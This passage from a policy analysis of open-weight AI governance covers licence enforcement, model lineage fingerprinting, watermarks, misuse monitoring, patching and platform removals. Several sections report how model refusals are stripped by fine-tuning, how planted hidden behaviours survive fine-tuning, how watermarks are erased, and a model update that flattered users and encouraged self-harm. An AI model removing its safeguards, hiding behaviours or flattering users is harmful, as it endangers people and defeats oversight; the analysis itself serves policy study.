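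The alternative is a contract, which someone who clicks "I agree" on Meta's official download page has probably made. But contracts bind only the people who enter into them. If that person uploads the model elsewhere without the terms, the next user has agreed to nothing. A link to the terms at the bottom of a page may not be enough to bind that user, because American courts are sceptical of terms that users had no clear notice of. The developer might sue the first person for leaving out the terms, but it would have to find them and prove the loss the breach caused, and the later user could keep using the model in the meantime.

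Federal copyright law can also override a contract used to recreate copyright where none exists. In 2022, an appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website for song lyrics, that Google had broken its terms of service by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its claim was really about control over copying, which is a matter for copyright law. A California judge reached a similar result in 2024, when X sued a company that had collected public posts from its site. Other courts follow a 1996 decision that usually lets such contracts stand, so the outcome may depend on where the developer sues.

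Terms that forbid building competing models are the most vulnerable, because they restrict copying and competition. Terms against harmful use are less vulnerable. A ban on impersonating real people, for example, concerns privacy and deception more than copying. It would still bind only those who had agreed to it.

### Enforcement so far

The clearest attempt at enforcement came in 2023, when Meta tried to keep its first LLaMA model restricted by sending takedown notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies. Meta gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices. The dispute concerned access to the model rather than how people used it.

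As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce terms on responsible use, although people do violate them. Stable Diffusion's terms forbid harassment, for example, but people have widely used modified versions to make sexual images of others without their consent. Companies that run closed models enforce their policies mostly by closing accounts, which isn't possible with open-weight models.

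Developers may also have reasons not to sue. Many trained their models on text from websites whose terms forbade it. If they persuaded a court that terms on a web page are binding, those websites could use the same ruling against them. If they lost, it would be public knowledge that their own terms were unenforceable.

Chae and colleagues would still keep the terms but improve them. They propose a version of Apache 2.0 written for models, with the acceptable-use policy built in, and a standard form for recording a model's origins and safety tests. A single document would remove the contradiction of a policy prohibiting uses that the licence allows, but it wouldn't create a copyright in the weights or bind someone who never agreed to it. Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement would be difficult and rely partly on other measures, such as warnings at download, reports from users and removal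 by platforms.

Those pressures can work on some people. A bank or hospital will usually have a lawyer read the licence before it builds a product on a model, and may avoid a forbidden use even if nobody is likely to sue. A platform that wants to remove a model can cite a breach of the terms. A fraudster running the model at home will ignore the terms, whether or not the model's page includes them.

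Stronger terms would also have drawbacks. Henderson and Lemley have mixed feelings about the weakness they describe, because companies have used such terms to intimidate researchers and shut out competitors. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, instead tries to give private terms some statutory backing. It requires certain developers to bind licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Revocation wouldn't disable weights already downloaded, but continuing to use them could then breach the statute as well as the licence.

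A law against a harmful act applies regardless of the model's licence. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The city didn't have to prove that the weights were copyrighted or that the owners had accepted a licence, but it did have to identify the websites.

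## Tracing copies, noticing misuse and correcting faults

San Francisco's city attorney was able to sue over fake sexual images because the websites that made them were public. Most people who run a downloaded model are harder to find, and by the time a model causes trouble it may have a new name. To respond, someone has to work out which original the model came from, notice how people are using it, and get a correction to every copy with the same fault. Researchers have made the most progress on tracing, though its error rates are still a serious problem on a site with millions of models.

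### Working out a model's parent

Uploaders' own declarations are the easiest evidence to use, but they are often sparse. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and reports that more than half of the fields for the licence and the method of reuse were empty. Its method fills such gaps using the configuration file, which lists the settings that software needs to load a model. People who adapt a model tend to remove general settings from this file and add ones for their own task. A program trained on these traces and on the tags on the model's page identified the model's type correctly 97.7% of the time and its intended task 91.3% of the time. Filling the gaps raised the number of lineage chains with a known method of reuse from 31,795 to 131,788. But the method relies on links that uploaders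 have declared, so it can suggest how someone made a derivative but can't reveal a parent model that they hid.

To find a hidden parent, investigators compare weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models that different teams train separately end up with unrelated weights, even if their designs match. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. A derivative therefore stays close to its parent, and this closeness works as a fingerprint that nobody had to add. One common measure treats matching sets of weights from two models as lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

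Similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The numerator multiplies each weight in one list by its counterpart in the other and adds up the results. The denominator corrects for the overall size of the weights. An exact copy scores 1, a lightly fine-tuned copy scores close to 1, and independently trained models score about 0.

Cisco, the network equipment company, released a free tool in April 2026 that combines this measure with four others, such as the pattern of weight sizes from the first layer to the last. It scores each pair of models from 0 to 1 and counts them as related at 0.70 or above. The score excludes vocabulary similarity, because unrelated models often split text into the same tokens. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), the company tested the tool on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated ones.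 It found 94.6% of the related pairs, and 98.1% of the pairs it called related were correct, which works out to three missed pairs and one false alarm.

The tool recognised every ordinary fine-tune and every quantized copy in the test. Its four errors all involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4. However, Cisco designed both the tool and the test, and the test covered only 111 pairs. The tool also classifies two models as related without checking their weights if their architecture specifications are identical. This is risky because two teams can train the same design independently, although the tool correctly separated Llama 2 from open_llama, an independent reproduction.

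### Comparing how models behave

Investigators can also compare what models do. The company VAIL runs a fixed text through a model and summarises how the model turns it into scores for the possible next tokens. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and Cisco's on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Nvidia's documentation shows that it built some on Qwen weights, some on Llama weights and some on its own.

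For each Nemotron model, the team ranked the other models in a catalogue by similarity and counted how many of the nearest were Qwen models. The team used the nearest 15 in Cisco's catalogue of 184 models and the nearest 100 in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159.

| Origin of the Nemotron model's weights | Qwen share of nearest models, by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share of nearest models, by behaviour (VAIL) |
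|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from the documentation, but they differ on the middle row, the models that Nvidia trained from scratch. The weights of these models are no closer to Qwen's than chance would suggest, though their behaviour is somewhat closer. A plausible reason is that Nvidia used Qwen models to generate some of its training data, so its models could have learned to behave like Qwen without containing any of Qwen's weights.

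Chang and colleagues accept that similar behaviour doesn't prove that one model descends from another, and note that shared designs, data or vocabularies can also make models look alike. They treat a fingerprint as evidence, but would name a parent model only with official documentation, a check of the saved weights or an authoritative outside analysis. Their averages describe groups of models and can't show where any single model came from. The researchers also work for the two companies whose tools they tested.

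Some derivatives are hard to trace with any current method. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that most research assumes a model has a single parent, but merged models have several, and nobody can yet accurately measure how much each contributed. Distillation can transfer abilities to a model with a completely different architecture, which leaves no matching weights to compare. Tracing models whose origins someone has deliberately disguised is also a largely unsolved problem.

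### Marks that developers add

A developer can also mark a model on purpose. The best-known watermarks are in a model's outputs. In one common design, the software that generates text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count how many tokens came from the favoured half. In an unmarked text of 200 tokens, about 100 would by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts.

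Marking software works well on a hosted model, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. Researchers have therefore tried to build marks into the weights. Some train the model to favour certain tokens whatever software runs it. Others implant an unusual response to a secret prompt, which an investigator can check for through an ordinary app. Still others add a faint pattern of noise to the weights, which only someone with the file can look for.

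These marks don't last well. *Open Technical Problems* cites tests in which ordinary fine-tuning, quantization, merging or pruning (deleting the less important weights) could make output watermarks undetectable. Some noise patterns survive substantial tampering, but distillation or a combination of changes can still defeat them. The review found no standard test for realistic combinations, such as fine-tuning followed by quantization, although popular models routinely go through that sequence. It also examined ten widely downloaded model families and found no mention of any provenance technique in their technical documentation.

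| Evidence | What an investigator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared parent | The model's page | Uploaders can leave it out or lie |
| Weight fingerprint | Both models' weights | Fails after drastic changes |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Detailed scores from both models | Similar training can look like descent |
| Implanted response | A way to send prompts | Further training may erase it |
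| Output watermark | Enough text, or an image | Users can switch it off or modify the model |

Even a permanent mark would identify the model, not the person using it, because everyone who downloads from a public page gets the same file. In a gated release, a developer could mark each copy differently and learn which recipient passed it on, but this is no longer possible once the weights are fully public.

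Weak output marks are also a problem for fact-checkers and social media companies, which, as Tse and colleagues point out, can't treat a missing watermark as a sign that a picture or text is genuine. A missing mark is almost no evidence of that while unmarked models are freely available, although a hosted model's mark can still show that the model produced something.

### Searching a whole platform

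Comparing two suspicious models is much easier than finding all the derivatives of one model on a site like Hugging Face. Suppose that 500 of its 2.14 million repositories contain derivatives of one model, and that a test detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of unrelated models. The figure of 500 and both percentages are invented.

- True derivatives flagged: 500 × 0.9 = 450
- Unrelated models flagged: 2,139,500 × 0.001 ≈ 2,140
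- Share of flagged models that are true derivatives: 450 / 2,590 ≈ 17%

The test wrongly flags only one in a thousand unrelated models, but about five in six flagged repositories would belong to people who had never used the model.

Cisco's one false alarm among 56 unrelated pairs is a rate of about 1.8%. At that rate, a search of all of Hugging Face would wrongly flag about 38,000 repositories. But one error in 56 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to nearly 10%. Cisco also deliberately included confusing pairs, and most unrelated models on Hugging Face are probably easier to tell apart. Testers would need about 3,000 unrelated pairs without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

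A platform can reduce false alarms by narrowing the search. If configuration files let it rule out all but 50,000 repositories without losing any true derivatives, the same test would flag only about 50 unrelated models, and 90% of its hits would be real. The platform could also run a second test on the 2,590 original hits. If that test caught 90% of the true derivatives and wrongly flagged 1% of the other models, it would leave 405 true derivatives and about 21 mistakes. This assumes the two tests make unrelated errors, which may be too optimistic if both fail on the same kind of model.

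The accuracy needed depends on the purpose. A researcher estimating how far a model has spread can correct for a known error rate, but a platform that removes models needs to be right about each one.

Checking every model on Hugging Face against the roughly 150 base models in Cisco's database would take about 320 million comparisons, whereas comparing every model with every other would take over two trillion. Cisco's tool doesn't need a graphics chip. The platform could run the check at upload, when it already has the files, and store each model's fingerprint so it only had to read the weights once. For ordinary fine-tunes and quantized copies, then, most of the tracing gap is institutional. For disguised, merged and distilled models it is technical, and for copies that never appear on a platform it is structural.

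### Noticing misuse without seeing use

Knowing a model's parent doesn't show how people are using it. Tse and colleagues explain that there is no central point from which to monitor downloaded weights, citing NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by the US standards institute on the difficulties of monitoring deployed AI systems. They suggest that developers look for indirect signs instead.

Abuse of hosted models is one sign of how similar downloaded models may be misused. If criminals are asking a hosted model to write a new type of scam message, others are probably trying the same with downloaded models. The hosting company can describe the pattern in a warning to others. But people with the most to hide have good reason to avoid hosted models, so this method mostly reveals what less careful people are doing.

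Uploaded models can be another sign of misuse. *Open Technical Problems* notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A model's page can show what its maker intended, but not how many people used the model or what for. Some people want a model without refusals for legitimate research. Privately shared derivatives don't appear at all.

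Investigations after an attack can provide more detail. Several large South Korean banks suffered breaches in late September and early October 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, which relied on public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Such evidence connects a model to real harm, but it arrives after the damage and depends on the attacker leaving traces. Investigators also can't tell from a model's name whether the attacker ran a private copy or used a hosted service, which might have kept records.

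Public databases of AI incidents collect such cases so that others can look for patterns. They depend on a victim or journalist noticing that AI was involved, identifying the model and reporting the incident, but a fraud victim usually sees only a convincing message. The number of entries for a model therefore depends as much on publicity as on how often people misuse it.

Security researchers can also scan the internet for computers running models, as SentinelLABS and Censys did in early 2026. Programs for running a model at home often accept requests over a network. If the owner leaves that connection open to the public, a scanner can find the machine and list its installed models. Such a scan is one of the few ways to see open-weight models outside the big hosting companies. It doesn't reveal what the owner asks the model, and it misses every laptop or server behind a working firewall.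 It is also more likely to find a student who forgot to change a setting than a competent criminal, who would close the connection.

Commercial traffic gives a better idea of scale. The three models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in October 2026 were Chinese, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Token counts measure how much people use a model but not what they use it for, so a fraud ring and a software company could generate the same number.

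All these signals are better at detecting common, careless misuse than at detecting a capable group that modifies a model privately and uses it once. More cooperation would still help, because hosts, security firms and developers each see different parts of the evidence. Tse and colleagues propose shared systems for early warning and incident response. These would need funding and agreement more than new technology, but they wouldn't show anyone what happens on a private machine.

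### Getting a correction to the copies

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier one. *Open Technical Problems* contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to withdraw that model.

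The developer of a downloaded model can publish corrected weights, but each holder must then hear about the fault, realise that their model has it, download the new version, repeat any fine-tuning or quantization, test the result and put it into service. Recognising an affected model is harder if its name has changed twice. Help Net Security notes that when nobody knows a model's lineage, the people responding to an incident can't tell whether a fault came from the parent or from later fine-tuning.

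A correction also has to pass down the lineage one derivation step at a time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of maintainers rebuild their derivatives whenever the parent is corrected. The correction then reaches 70% of derivatives after one step, 49% after two and 34% after three. If one maintainer loses interest, the models derived from theirs don't get the correction either. Repackagers matter especially because so many downloads go through them.

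Fine-tuning a faulty model doesn't reliably remove the fault. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in a model survived fine-tuning. Because the flaws were planted, the experiments don't show that every fault persists, but they do mean that a company can't assume a model is safe just because it has fine-tuned it.

Whether people who hold a copy of a model want a fault corrected depends on the fault. If the model writes insecure code, most users want the correction, and the main difficulty is reaching them. If it helps with cyberattacks, the people who cause the most concern want to keep the fault, and they can ignore the new version or strip out whatever it added. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes an assessment in which further modification cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight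 model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Better notification can close much of the gap for people who want a correction, but the gap is structural for those who don't.

The food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it could move most of its uses of Chinese open-weight models to another model almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. These are the company's own estimates for switching to a different model. Installing a corrected version of the same model should usually be quicker, since less of the surrounding system has to change, but a firm with its own fine-tuned version would still have to rebuild and test it.

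Download counts are a poor guide to how widely a model is used and to how fast a correction spreads, and old copies keep running without generating downloads. A better measure would be to survey a sample of known users about which version they run, then survey them again a month later. This would miss unknown users, but it would show whether the ordinary route for corrections works.

### Finding out what companies run

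The House Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee published their *Joint Investigation Report* on 20 November 2026, after seven months of document requests and briefings. They focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees concluded that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. A company can download a model without a contract with the developer or even an account, so there may be no payment or customer record to follow.

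The three cases show how much use of open-weight models can go unseen. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models in customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

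The committees chose three companies as illustrations and say the list isn't exhaustive, so these cases can't show how common the practice is. To support the wider claim, the committees also cited China's large share of downloads, which measures copying more than use. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". This is compatible with the committees' figures, since 80,000 conversations a day could still be a small part of that activity. The two Republican chairmen behind the report want American companies to rely less on Chinese technology, but their factual account of the three firms draws largely on material the firms provided.

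The committees learned which models DoorDash used because the company had kept records and shared them when Congress asked. A fingerprint or internet scan would not have revealed as much about a system inside a private company. When authorities can identify a business, the gap in tracking its use of models is mostly institutional.

The committees made 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several that would improve knowledge of which models are in use, including a standard for recording where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials". A bill of materials lists the components in a product, and software companies already use them to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects anything they sell.

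The American cybersecurity agency CISA said in 2023 that these lists should include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency Supply and Demand Based Paths Toward AIBOMs* (2026). CISA and its G7 partners have since published guidance on the lists' minimum contents. CyberMaterial reports that the guidance is voluntary and covers models, datasets, software components, providers, licences and dependencies.

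A bill of materials depends on what suppliers disclose. Before an outsider identified Composer 2's parent, a customer could have correctly listed the model by name without knowing that it came from Kimi. Chang and colleagues suggest combining disclosure with technical checks in proportion to the risk. For example, a buyer could ask a supplier to let an independent laboratory compare the weights with those of known models. The base-rate problem is much smaller here because the laboratory has only one model to examine and often a good idea of where it came from.

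According to the Reuters story, Trump administration officials at the Treasury and the White House science office discussed a simpler measure, which would make American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. Three people described the plan as a way to discourage reliance on those models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

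Such a rule would make some hidden use public, but it would need a definition of a Chinese model. Several Nemotron models come from an American company but have weights derived from Qwen's. Thomson Reuters says it has "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure. Readers couldn't tell from a country label whether any of these models has a particular security flaw, and the rule wouldn't cover companies that run flawed models from other countries. For corrections to reach the companies that need them, disclosures would have to name the parent model and the exact version, whatever the country of origin.

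## Removing models from download platforms: platform rules and commercial pressure

A download platform can delete a harmful derivative without help from the developer, the uploader or a court. But it can delete only its own copies, so the effect of a removal depends on how many people would look for the model elsewhere.

### How a removal works

In June 2022, Hugging Face first publicly faced the question of whether to remove a model. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes the case. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained an open language model, GPT-4chan, on over 130 million posts from a 4chan board known for far-right extremism. He let it post more than 30,000 messages on the board and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added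 warnings and disabled the features that let visitors run it with a click. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case, and its staff eventually blocked access completely, though one user objected that "a model is a tool".

Gorwa and Veale take that objection seriously. Moderators can judge a video by watching it, but a model can produce material that nobody has made yet. One person might use GPT-4chan to study how to detect hate speech and another to mass-produce it. Platforms had responded with licences, access limits, automated checks and policies drafted in public, which Gorwa and Veale considered useful but limited.

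Hugging Face now has a written content policy. The copy kept by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, is dated 10 April 2025. Anyone can report a repository by giving a reason, which opens a public discussion on its page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide. Copyright owners send a separate takedown notice. If the uploader files a valid objection, the owner has 14 business days to take legal action. Uploaders can also appeal moderation decisions, first to the company and then to an outside dispute body.

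Platforms have several options short of deletion:

| What the platform does | Whom it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes or disables the repository | People who have not yet downloaded the files | Earlier downloads and copies on other pages |
| Gates the repository | People who won't accept the conditions or share their details | Copies that approved users pass on |
| Switches off the hosted demo | People who can't run the model themselves | The download |
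| Hides the page from search | People who browse | Access for anyone with the link |
| Suspends the account | The uploader, until they open another account | Other people's uploads |

The rules vary between platforms. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) compares the policies of seven sites that host image models. All seven forbid or restrict models that imitate real people. Civitai and Hugging Face also restrict depictions of cruel violence. ModelScope's policy doesn't mention these, but it does restrict political misinformation and a wider range of sexual content.

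Even platforms that share a rule can differ in what it covers. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without consent, but its policy does not explicitly forbid models of real people, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* points out. Moderators therefore have to judge what a model is for, often from a page with very little information.

Platforms can also fail to enforce their written rules. In July 2025, journalists sent Hugging Face a list of models made to generate sexual images of celebrities. The company removed only some of them and did not ban the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A spokesperson said the team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it.

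### The argument for commercial pressure

Platforms depend on other businesses for payments, computing power and investment. Those businesses can threaten to leave within days, and their demands apply in every country where a platform operates. Some people therefore expect commercial pressure to regulate the field without new laws.

Most people get their models from a few convenient sites, so a removal there affects most users even if determined ones find copies elsewhere. The concentration of Hugging Face's downloads in 1.5% of its repositories supports this, as does Tse and colleagues' point that ordinary users rely on versions someone else has already modified.

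Suppliers have changed platforms' behaviour before. OctoML supplied the computing for Civitai's image generator, and OctoML's executives said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". After journalists reported this, both companies added measures to stop abuse, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Insurers could in principle apply similar pressure by refusing cover, but the best-documented cases involve suppliers and payment firms.

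### Civitai's ban on models of real people

The largest test came in 2025 at Civitai, which hosted many adapters that make a general image model reproduce a particular person's face and body. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) surveyed 221,304 files on the site and found that 33,804, or 15%, were labeled as models of real people.

In April 2025, payment processors pushed Civitai to ban several kinds of sexual content. The site also stopped paying creators for content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned models of real people. Civitai's card processor stopped serving the site on 23 May, LA Weekly reports.

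Civitai's ban on real-people content cannot be attributed to commercial pressure alone, because the company also cited new American and European rules, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The US Congress had just passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Payment firms may have been reacting to the same political mood.

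404 Media reports, using data from Wagner and Cetinic, that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. That is more than the two had flagged in their survey, probably because the list of deletions covered more files. Civitai had given uploaders brief notice, and volunteers used the time to save copies. By July, a journalist had found over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, about a tenth. The share that survived was probably higher, since this count left out other sites and private collections.

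Some users moved to another site, Tensor.Art. In July 2025, it too "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment firms could therefore also put pressure on the commercial sites that users moved to.

The copies on Hugging Face were hard to find by accident. Their uploaders had given them generic names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name turned up nothing. Users had to know about an outside index that matched the old names to the new pages. The effect of the ban therefore differed between users:

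| User | Likely effect of the ban |
|---|---|
| Had already downloaded the model | None |
| Followed the volunteers' archive | A brief interruption, if someone had saved the model |
| Searched the main sites for a person's name | Lost access, at least for a time |
| Wanted a model of someone new | Had to train one or pay somebody to do it |

In the access formula, *s* (the share of blocked users who find another source) was low for people who only searched the main sites and high for those who knew about the archive. Nobody has measured the size of either group. As an example with invented figures, if Civitai had supplied 90% of users and a fifth of them had found the archive, 28% of all users would have kept access (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2). The one-tenth of models that reappeared can't be used to estimate *s*, because volunteers may have saved the most popular models first, and a few popular models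 can serve most users.

By the end of May 2026, Wang and colleagues had found only 935 openly advertised models of real people across eight platforms, compared with Wagner and Cetinic's earlier count of 33,804. This is consistent with a large drop in open supply, but their keyword search would have missed models with disguised names, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is a real decline. The ban probably prevented some abuse by people who wouldn't look beyond the main sites, which makes it worth having even though others can still find the models elsewhere.

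### How much moved elsewhere

Wang and colleagues found 23,947 harmful image models on eight sites, counting each version and copy separately. They classed a model as harmful if it was advertised for a purpose that at least one of the sites forbids or restricts, such as sexual content or copyright infringement. One of the sites was an archive that publishes no content policy and mostly links to files stored elsewhere. Of the harmful models added to the archive in April 2025, 79% were added on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

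Most of what the paper calls a mass migration looks more like making backups. Only 997 of the archive's 8,318 harmful models (12%) had disappeared from their original platform. Uploads of new harmful models to Civitai also hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The April rules did not yet include the full ban on real people, so these figures are weak evidence about that ban.

The paper also reports that platforms had mirrored 41% of the harmful models from one another. That figure depends heavily on the archive, which holds only copies by design. Without the archive, 1,442 of the remaining 15,629 models, or about 9%, were marked as mirrored. The more serious finding is that people can still download 997 banned models, though the survival rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other banned models vanished completely.

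Making fewer models available may not reduce the number of fake images. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened after two events in 2025. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake pornography sites, closed because a service provider had cut it off. The researchers followed three other websites from November 2024 to September 2025. They used activity in each site's other pornographic categories to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the two events.

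Deepfake posts and requests rose above that estimate on all three sites and stayed there. This suggests that a closure shouldn't be judged only by the activity that ended on the closed site. But the study doesn't subtract the activity that ended on MrDeepfakes, so it can't show whether total activity rose or fell. On one site, the increase began before either event. The researchers also found no sign that the three sites were taking images down, so the result doesn't show what would happen if every large site enforced the law.

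### Language models without safeguards

Language models have had no comparable purge. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models on Hugging Face by March 2025 that people had altered or trained to answer requests that safeguards would normally block. Only 16.5% carried the label "Not For All Audiences", and models with this label can still be downloaded. The paper treats the label as a sign that Hugging Face had found a breach of its policy, but Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes it as a repository metadata tag that helps people avoid violent or sexual content.

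10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original altered models and, separately, 8,164 repackaged, quantized copies between January 2024 and early March 2026. An AI model sorted them and nobody measured its error rate, so the totals are approximate. The two studies used different methods, so the difference between their counts isn't evidence of a trend.

The 10a Labs count works out at 2.4 copies per original, but one producer raises that average. Other people repackaged its 192 models about 1,800 times, or more than nine times each. The average for all other producers is about 1.9. Some originals may have no copies, and deleting one of those would remove it from public view.

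In 2026, after the count ended, an account that had published 936 of the repackaged copies disappeared from Hugging Face, along with all its models. 10a Labs doesn't say whether the platform removed the account or the owner closed it.

| | Before | After, if nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Repackaged copies in the count | 8,164 | 7,228 |
| Original altered models in the count | 3,471 | 3,471 |

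The account held 11% of the copies, only about as many models as people uploaded in a month. In early 2026, between 879 and 1,077 new altered models or copies appeared on Hugging Face each month. The account had mostly repackaged other people's work, so many users could switch to another copy or compress the original themselves. The removal probably stopped only people who relied on that account and didn't look elsewhere. 10a Labs reports that copies of the account's models persist elsewhere, but not how many or who uses them.

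Removing a model's refusals has also become easier. Before November 2025, it took some knowledge of how language models work inside. A free tool then reduced the job to one command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. A platform that waits for complaints about individual models will struggle to keep up.

Yet the same data also suggest that convenience matters. Three accounts, including the one that disappeared, had produced 52% of the repackaged copies. Of 1,643 applications built on altered models, 43% mentioned one popular service that installs a model with a single command, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of applications grew as that service matured, several months before the surge in new models. Removing a model from the most convenient source could therefore matter more than deleting dozens of obscure copies.

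The case for blanket removal is weaker here than for models of real people. 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious. The others, which included chatbots, security tools and programs for processing documents, could have legitimate or harmful uses. Platforms could start by removing models advertised for fraud or malware, but a skilled attacker can use one advertised as a general assistant.

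### Where commercial pressure falls short

Payment firms apply their standards unevenly. Stripe refused business from the adult industry while processing payments for sites that produced AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*. Platforms can also switch payment methods. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite Civitai's move to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew, and earlier studies in which financial pressure did little to deter other problematic content.

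Customers also pay for some of the supply. Wang and colleagues report that one group of image-model makers displayed 914 completed commissions. 10a Labs describes an AI company that commissioned a language model with its refusals removed. Community members then repackaged that model 73 times. Businesses like these lose customers if they become stricter.

Public criticism can be slow to change a platform's practices, as Hugging Face shows. In July 2026, a year after the reports about celebrity models, the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested the most popular image-editing tools on the site. Seven of the top nine undressed a woman in an image when plainly asked to, and only 3% of the tools it audited had any moderation, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. Those tools run in Hugging Face's own cloud service, so the fact that downloaded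 models can't be recalled doesn't explain the lack of moderation.

*Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the European Commission said it was examining the findings. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban on AI systems that generate such images took effect. The Commission immediately asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. All four help people find finished apps, and none is a download platform for models. The ban may still put pressure on Hugging Face.

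Platforms could catch exact copies of removed models with existing technology, so their failure to do so is an institutional gap. Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted Civitai models included each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Exact copies have the same hash even if uploaders rename them. A journalist used the list to find thousands of copies, and Hugging Face could run a similar check on every upload. It already has uploads scanned for malicious code, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator. Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms share the hashes of models they have removed.

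The check would work well on the archive's files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. About four-fifths of the repositories had no description or an empty one, so ordinary visitors had little reason to report them. But deleting whole repositories could remove a lot of harmless material. One repository contained 9,982 files, and the researchers had identified 365 of them as harmful models.

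Changing a single byte gives a file a new hash, so to recognize the altered file a platform would have to compare the weights themselves, which would produce some errors. Hash lists would also not affect private copies or sites that ignore the lists. If Hugging Face removed the archive's files, volunteers could move them to a host with looser rules and update the links. Stopping that host from distributing them would take joint action by other platforms, its suppliers or the country where it operates.

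## Restricting use through cloud hosts, chips and trade law

Volunteers can move a banned model's files to another host in an afternoon, but running the model requires a machine with enough memory to load it. For the largest models, that machine is expensive, and only a few companies make its chips. Governments can impose legal obligations on those chipmakers and on the companies that rent out the machines.

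### What it takes to run a model

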